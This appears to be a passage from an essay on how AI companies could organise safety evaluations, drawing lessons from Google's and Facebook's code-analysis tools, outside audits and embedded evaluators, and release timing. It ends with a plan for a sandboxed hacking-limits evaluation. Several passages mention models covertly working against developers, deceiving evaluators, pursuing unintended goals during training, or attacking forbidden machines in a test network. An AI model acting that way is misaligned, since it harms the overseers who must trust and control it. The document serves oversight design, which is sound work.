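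Only 2% of the developers surveyed about such patches objected, complaining of busywork. Developers rated few of the faults in existing code as real problems, so they probably accepted the patches mainly because doing so took little effort. Google also has a culture in which owners usually approve changes to old code. The patches would be less welcome at a company whose engineers prefer to leave working code alone.

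An AI company could run a new evaluation on every model it already uses, repair the ones that fail, and only then let the evaluation block the next model. The first step is easy to copy and shows how often the evaluation is wrong before a launch depends on it. Repairing the models is harder, because Error Prone relies on corrections that a program can write and test, and a harmful model has no faulty line of code to correct.

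The method is better suited to the setup around a model, such as a test environment's network settings or the training tasks. Anthropic's clean-up of its training environments in April 2026 followed a similar order, although the environments' owners had to make the repairs themselves.

### Specialists who pass on what matters

Facebook's Zoncolan looks for ways data from an outsider could reach a sensitive part of the website's code. In one example, an attacker could enter text that redirected a form and deleted a user's account. Most of the engineers whose code it checks are not security experts, so Facebook decides who sees a finding first based on how reliable that kind of finding is.

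Zoncolan comments directly on the developer's change when it reports the most reliable kinds of finding. Less certain findings go to the security engineer on call, who blocks the change if the finding is correct and helps the developer rewrite it. All other findings go onto a list covering the whole codebase. Security engineers work through the list and file tasks for the product teams, with advice on the fix. If a finding is wrong, they file a task for Zoncolan's developers instead.

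In 2019, Facebook reported that its Zoncolan tool had detected 43.3% of its severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outside researchers. The company gave the share of findings that someone acted on as "above 80%" in one place and "close to 80%" in another. Only about a third of the tool's rules ran on new changes, but over six months it caught 211 severe issues in those changes, compared with 122 in existing code.

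The 43.3% is a share of known severe bugs, so it leaves out any that nobody found. The action rate is not directly comparable with the 70% of Infer's findings that developers fixed during code review, because it can include findings that were never fixed. For findings on the long list, an action can be a specialist's decision to file a task, which a product team may then leave undone.

Google gave up sorting FindBugs warnings by hand because there were too many. Facebook's specialists had fewer findings to review because the tool handled the most reliable ones itself, and severe security bugs justify an expert's time. The same conditions would apply to safety evaluations. Anthropic already has people who judge what its monitors flag, and they sometimes dismissed correct flags. Facebook's arrangement partly addresses this problem because the specialist can block a change, and a finding judged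 wrong becomes a task for the tool's developers, who have a reason to look at it again.

The volume of material may be harder to manage. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

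Zoncolan's developers also started from a list of past security failures and asked how a program could have caught each one. They later learned of about 11 bugs the tool had missed, through reports from outside researchers and manual reviews. AI companies have fewer incidents to learn from. The worst outcomes they test for have not happened, so they can't count how many warnings of them their specialists have overlooked.

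### Letting teams write their own checks

Only a few people at Google knew how to write a FindBugs check, so one small team had to write them all. Tricorder, the platform that replaced this arrangement, runs the checks, displays their findings and collects complaints, but anyone can contribute a check. As of January 2018, people outside the Tricorder team had contributed 125 of the platform's 146 analysers. Sadowski and colleagues say that contributors have often just debugged faulty code themselves, so new checks tend to save developers time.

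The central team can still switch off a noisy analyser, but projects can choose some of their checks. About 70 analyses were optional, and 2,500 projects had turned on at least one. Some teams asked for their own checks to block changes. These were typically very specific rules that produced no false alarms. Teams seem to resist a blocking check less when they have written the rule themselves.

Each day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times and developers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times. These counts leave out findings that nobody clicked on, but they show that the platform team learned very quickly which checks annoyed people.

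An AI company could copy Google's division of labour. Specialists in biology or hacking would write the evaluations, and a central team would provide access to the models, sealed test environments and a record of results. However, a developer who writes a check at Google benefits when it catches a fault, while a product team with a launch date benefits when its model passes. Such a team can still contribute useful tests, as long as someone else sets the threshold for passing.

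The central team would also learn much more slowly which evaluations were any good. Suppose that an evaluation wrongly fails one acceptable model in ten, and that the company runs it on 12 acceptable models a year. The chance of seeing no wrong failure all year is

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

A rule like Google's for switching off noisy checks would need years of results. Somebody has to examine each failure by hand instead.

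### Audits and embedded evaluators

All three arrangements leave the company to judge itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors with access to confidential information verify AI companies' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions. Their conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, for example after a major new release.

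The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more and take less on trust. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal is still a design, and there is no evidence yet that audited AI companies have fewer incidents. Some of its contributors work for evaluators that would gain business from it.

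In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Leading AI companies then signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included outside auditors or evaluators.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with this kind of access and would publish its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed an Anthropic risk report, using internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

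OpenAI named four assessors in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the work of two of them. The main arrangements at the two companies are:

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks and publish the results | Access like an employee's |
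| Accenture | Anthropic | Embedded evaluation | Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Test whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with limited access |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and test its monitors | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
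| Transluce | OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the inside of models and help to debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors, but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed, Mother Jones reports. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

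Accenture's independence is a separate concern. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, but Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A firm of Accenture's size is unlikely to depend on one client, but a group of evaluators has published an open letter against combining evaluation with other significant business.

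All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them. A legal duty to undergo audits, such as the one in Illinois SB 315, makes that harder, but it does not by itself ensure that anyone acts on the auditor's findings.

### Do outsiders solve the ownership problem?

An outside evaluator cannot be an owner in the sense used here, because it has no authority to change the model. It must pass its findings to somebody in the company who has that authority, so outside evaluation adds a handover. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

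NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's terms also let Apollo's staff talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns in such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

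A company has good reason to protect its secrets, but an assessor who can speak only to approved people might never hear informal remarks, which can be valuable evidence. For example, the only warning before the sycophantic GPT-4o update came from testers who felt that the model was slightly off.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

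Outside evaluators help more when the right person knows about a problem but would prefer to ignore it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. A published finding can reach customers, regulators and journalists, so a manager can't easily dismiss it in private. However, outside evaluation doesn't make anyone responsible for fixing the problem.

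Goodfire has the shortest handover because its findings go mainly to the researchers who can change the model. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Working closely with those researchers helps get findings acted on but can make an evaluator less independent, so it is sensible for OpenAI to use assessors with different roles.

Outsiders can read only a small part of what a large AI company produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that METR's team of six can audit such a company. He offers no data, but the Hugging Face investigation also gives reason for doubt. Money may be less of a constraint for METR, which reports raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it still has to find people with the right skills.

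### Should evaluations be tied to releases?

Many safety policies require companies to test a model before releasing it publicly. Critics say that launches are already rushed, so any work that could delay one will be finished on time regardless of quality, and safety researchers will spend their time on hurried paperwork. They would prefer companies to report every quarter, or within about a month of a release, and to treat the results for one model as evidence about the next. They accept that this works only while progress is slow enough to leave a margin of safety between reports.

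METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a model can cause harm even if no customer has used it. Somebody could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

Defenders of release requirements reply that a release is when others can make a company wait. A quarterly report may be prepared more carefully, but customers may already be using the model by the time the report appears.

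There is some evidence that testing before a release is rushed. Interviewees in China described red teaming that began just before release, and Irregular said that a typical round of its tests takes two or three days. But nobody has compared evaluations tied to a release with evaluations on a fixed schedule, and a quarterly deadline could also lead to rushed work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows at least that assessment on a separate schedule is possible. The participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used them, and approved which of that information METR could publish. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model.

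The summer's incidents support the case for earlier testing. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does embedded evaluations itself, but the timing supports its argument. OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models before deployment since GPT-4, so outside testing need not wait for the final version.

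A company may be willing to delay work before the release stage. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until new security requirements were in place, though it did so voluntarily and after a public failure. Outsiders had to take its word that the run had stopped, but anyone can see whether a model is on sale. The better argument for release requirements is therefore that outsiders can verify the delay, not that companies will wait only at release.

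Suppose a company's staff use each new model for eight weeks before its release, and the company publishes a safety report every 13 weeks, on dates unrelated to its releases. A report will fall within those eight weeks for about 62% of models (8 out of 13). The other 38% will reach customers before any report has covered them. A release requirement would cover every model, but only after staff had used it for eight weeks.

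The best time to run an evaluation also depends on the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* explains that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only when a model is widely available, so tests for it can be run close to release. Models that act autonomously or deceive their evaluators may cause harm earlier. Some evaluations are too expensive to repeat for every model, such as trials in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. The Forum suggests running these periodically.

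Few people seem to want to abolish tests before release. METR calls them "likely a necessary measure", and Brundage and colleagues combine periodic audits with reviews after major changes. Companies could reasonably do slow, expensive studies and company-wide reviews on a fixed schedule, and require models to pass short tests for severe risks before internal use and again before release. The team would then have already run the release test once, which should reduce the rush.

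### A plan for one new evaluation

Suppose an AI company runs an evaluation to find out whether its models stay within the limits of a hacking exercise. The company puts a model in a sealed, simulated network and tells it which machines it is allowed to attack. The model can also reach machines that are off limits, and a program flags every run in which it appears to attack one of them.

Before the evaluation becomes a gate, the company runs it on all the models its staff already use, corrects mistakes in the evaluation and restricts any model that fails. After that, the rules are as follows:

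| Part | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The manager responsible for the whole model, who can order retraining, filters or restricted access | Reasoning: the finding concerns no single component |
| Maintainer | A named engineer on the evaluation team, with a deputy, who confirms before every run that the network is closed and the exercise has a solution | Anthropic's account of its incidents, and Facebook's praise for a dedicated team |
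| Recipient | The security specialist on call, who reads each flagged run within one working day and sends confirmed ones to the owner | Zoncolan, and the unread e-mails at Knight Capital |
| Threshold | No confirmed attack on a forbidden machine in 600 runs | Arithmetic, with a tolerated rate that the company has to choose |
| Waiver | The head of safety and an executive with no stake in the launch date must both agree in writing, and the waiver ends after 30 days or when the model changes | NASA's two approvals; no evidence for the 30 days |
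| Deadline | The first test finishes before general internal use; the last one starts ten working days before release | The Forum's estimate that tests near a threshold take from a few days to two weeks |

The threshold needs the most explanation. If a model attacked a forbidden machine in 0.5% of runs, the chance that it would pass is

0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the company would catch such a model about 95% of the time. However, a model that attacked in only 0.1% of runs would also fail about 45% of the time. If the company considers a 0.1% rate acceptable, and someone funds the extra runs, it could allow one attack in 950 runs. It would still catch about 95% of the models with the higher rate, but would stop a model with the 0.1% rate only about 25% of the time.

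A pass would not rule out rarer behaviour. Anthropic found six incidents in 141,006 runs. If attacks were equally rare here, 600 runs would have about a 2.5% chance of including one. The new exercise should reveal more because it puts forbidden machines within reach in every run, but nobody knows how much more.

If the model fails, the owner has five working days to choose a remedy, and the maintainer then runs the evaluation again. The company can't put the model into general internal use, or on the market if it has reached the last test, until it passes or both people sign a waiver. A missing answer counts as a refusal. The outside evaluators see every waiver and may publish how many the company has granted. Each quarter, the evaluation team reviews the flagged runs that the specialist dismissed, in case some were real attacks.

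Sending findings to a named specialist is the best supported part of this plan, though the evidence comes from ordinary software and mostly from the companies' own accounts. Google had success repairing existing faults in its code first, but only the trial run on existing models can be applied to safety evaluations with much confidence. The waiver rule follows NASA's practice and the Frontier Model Forum's description of decision-makers who formally accept the remaining risk. Neither source measures whether such rules prevent bad releases. The 0.5% limit and the five-day deadline are judgements, which the company should write down before the first result arrives and revise if they turn out to be wrong.
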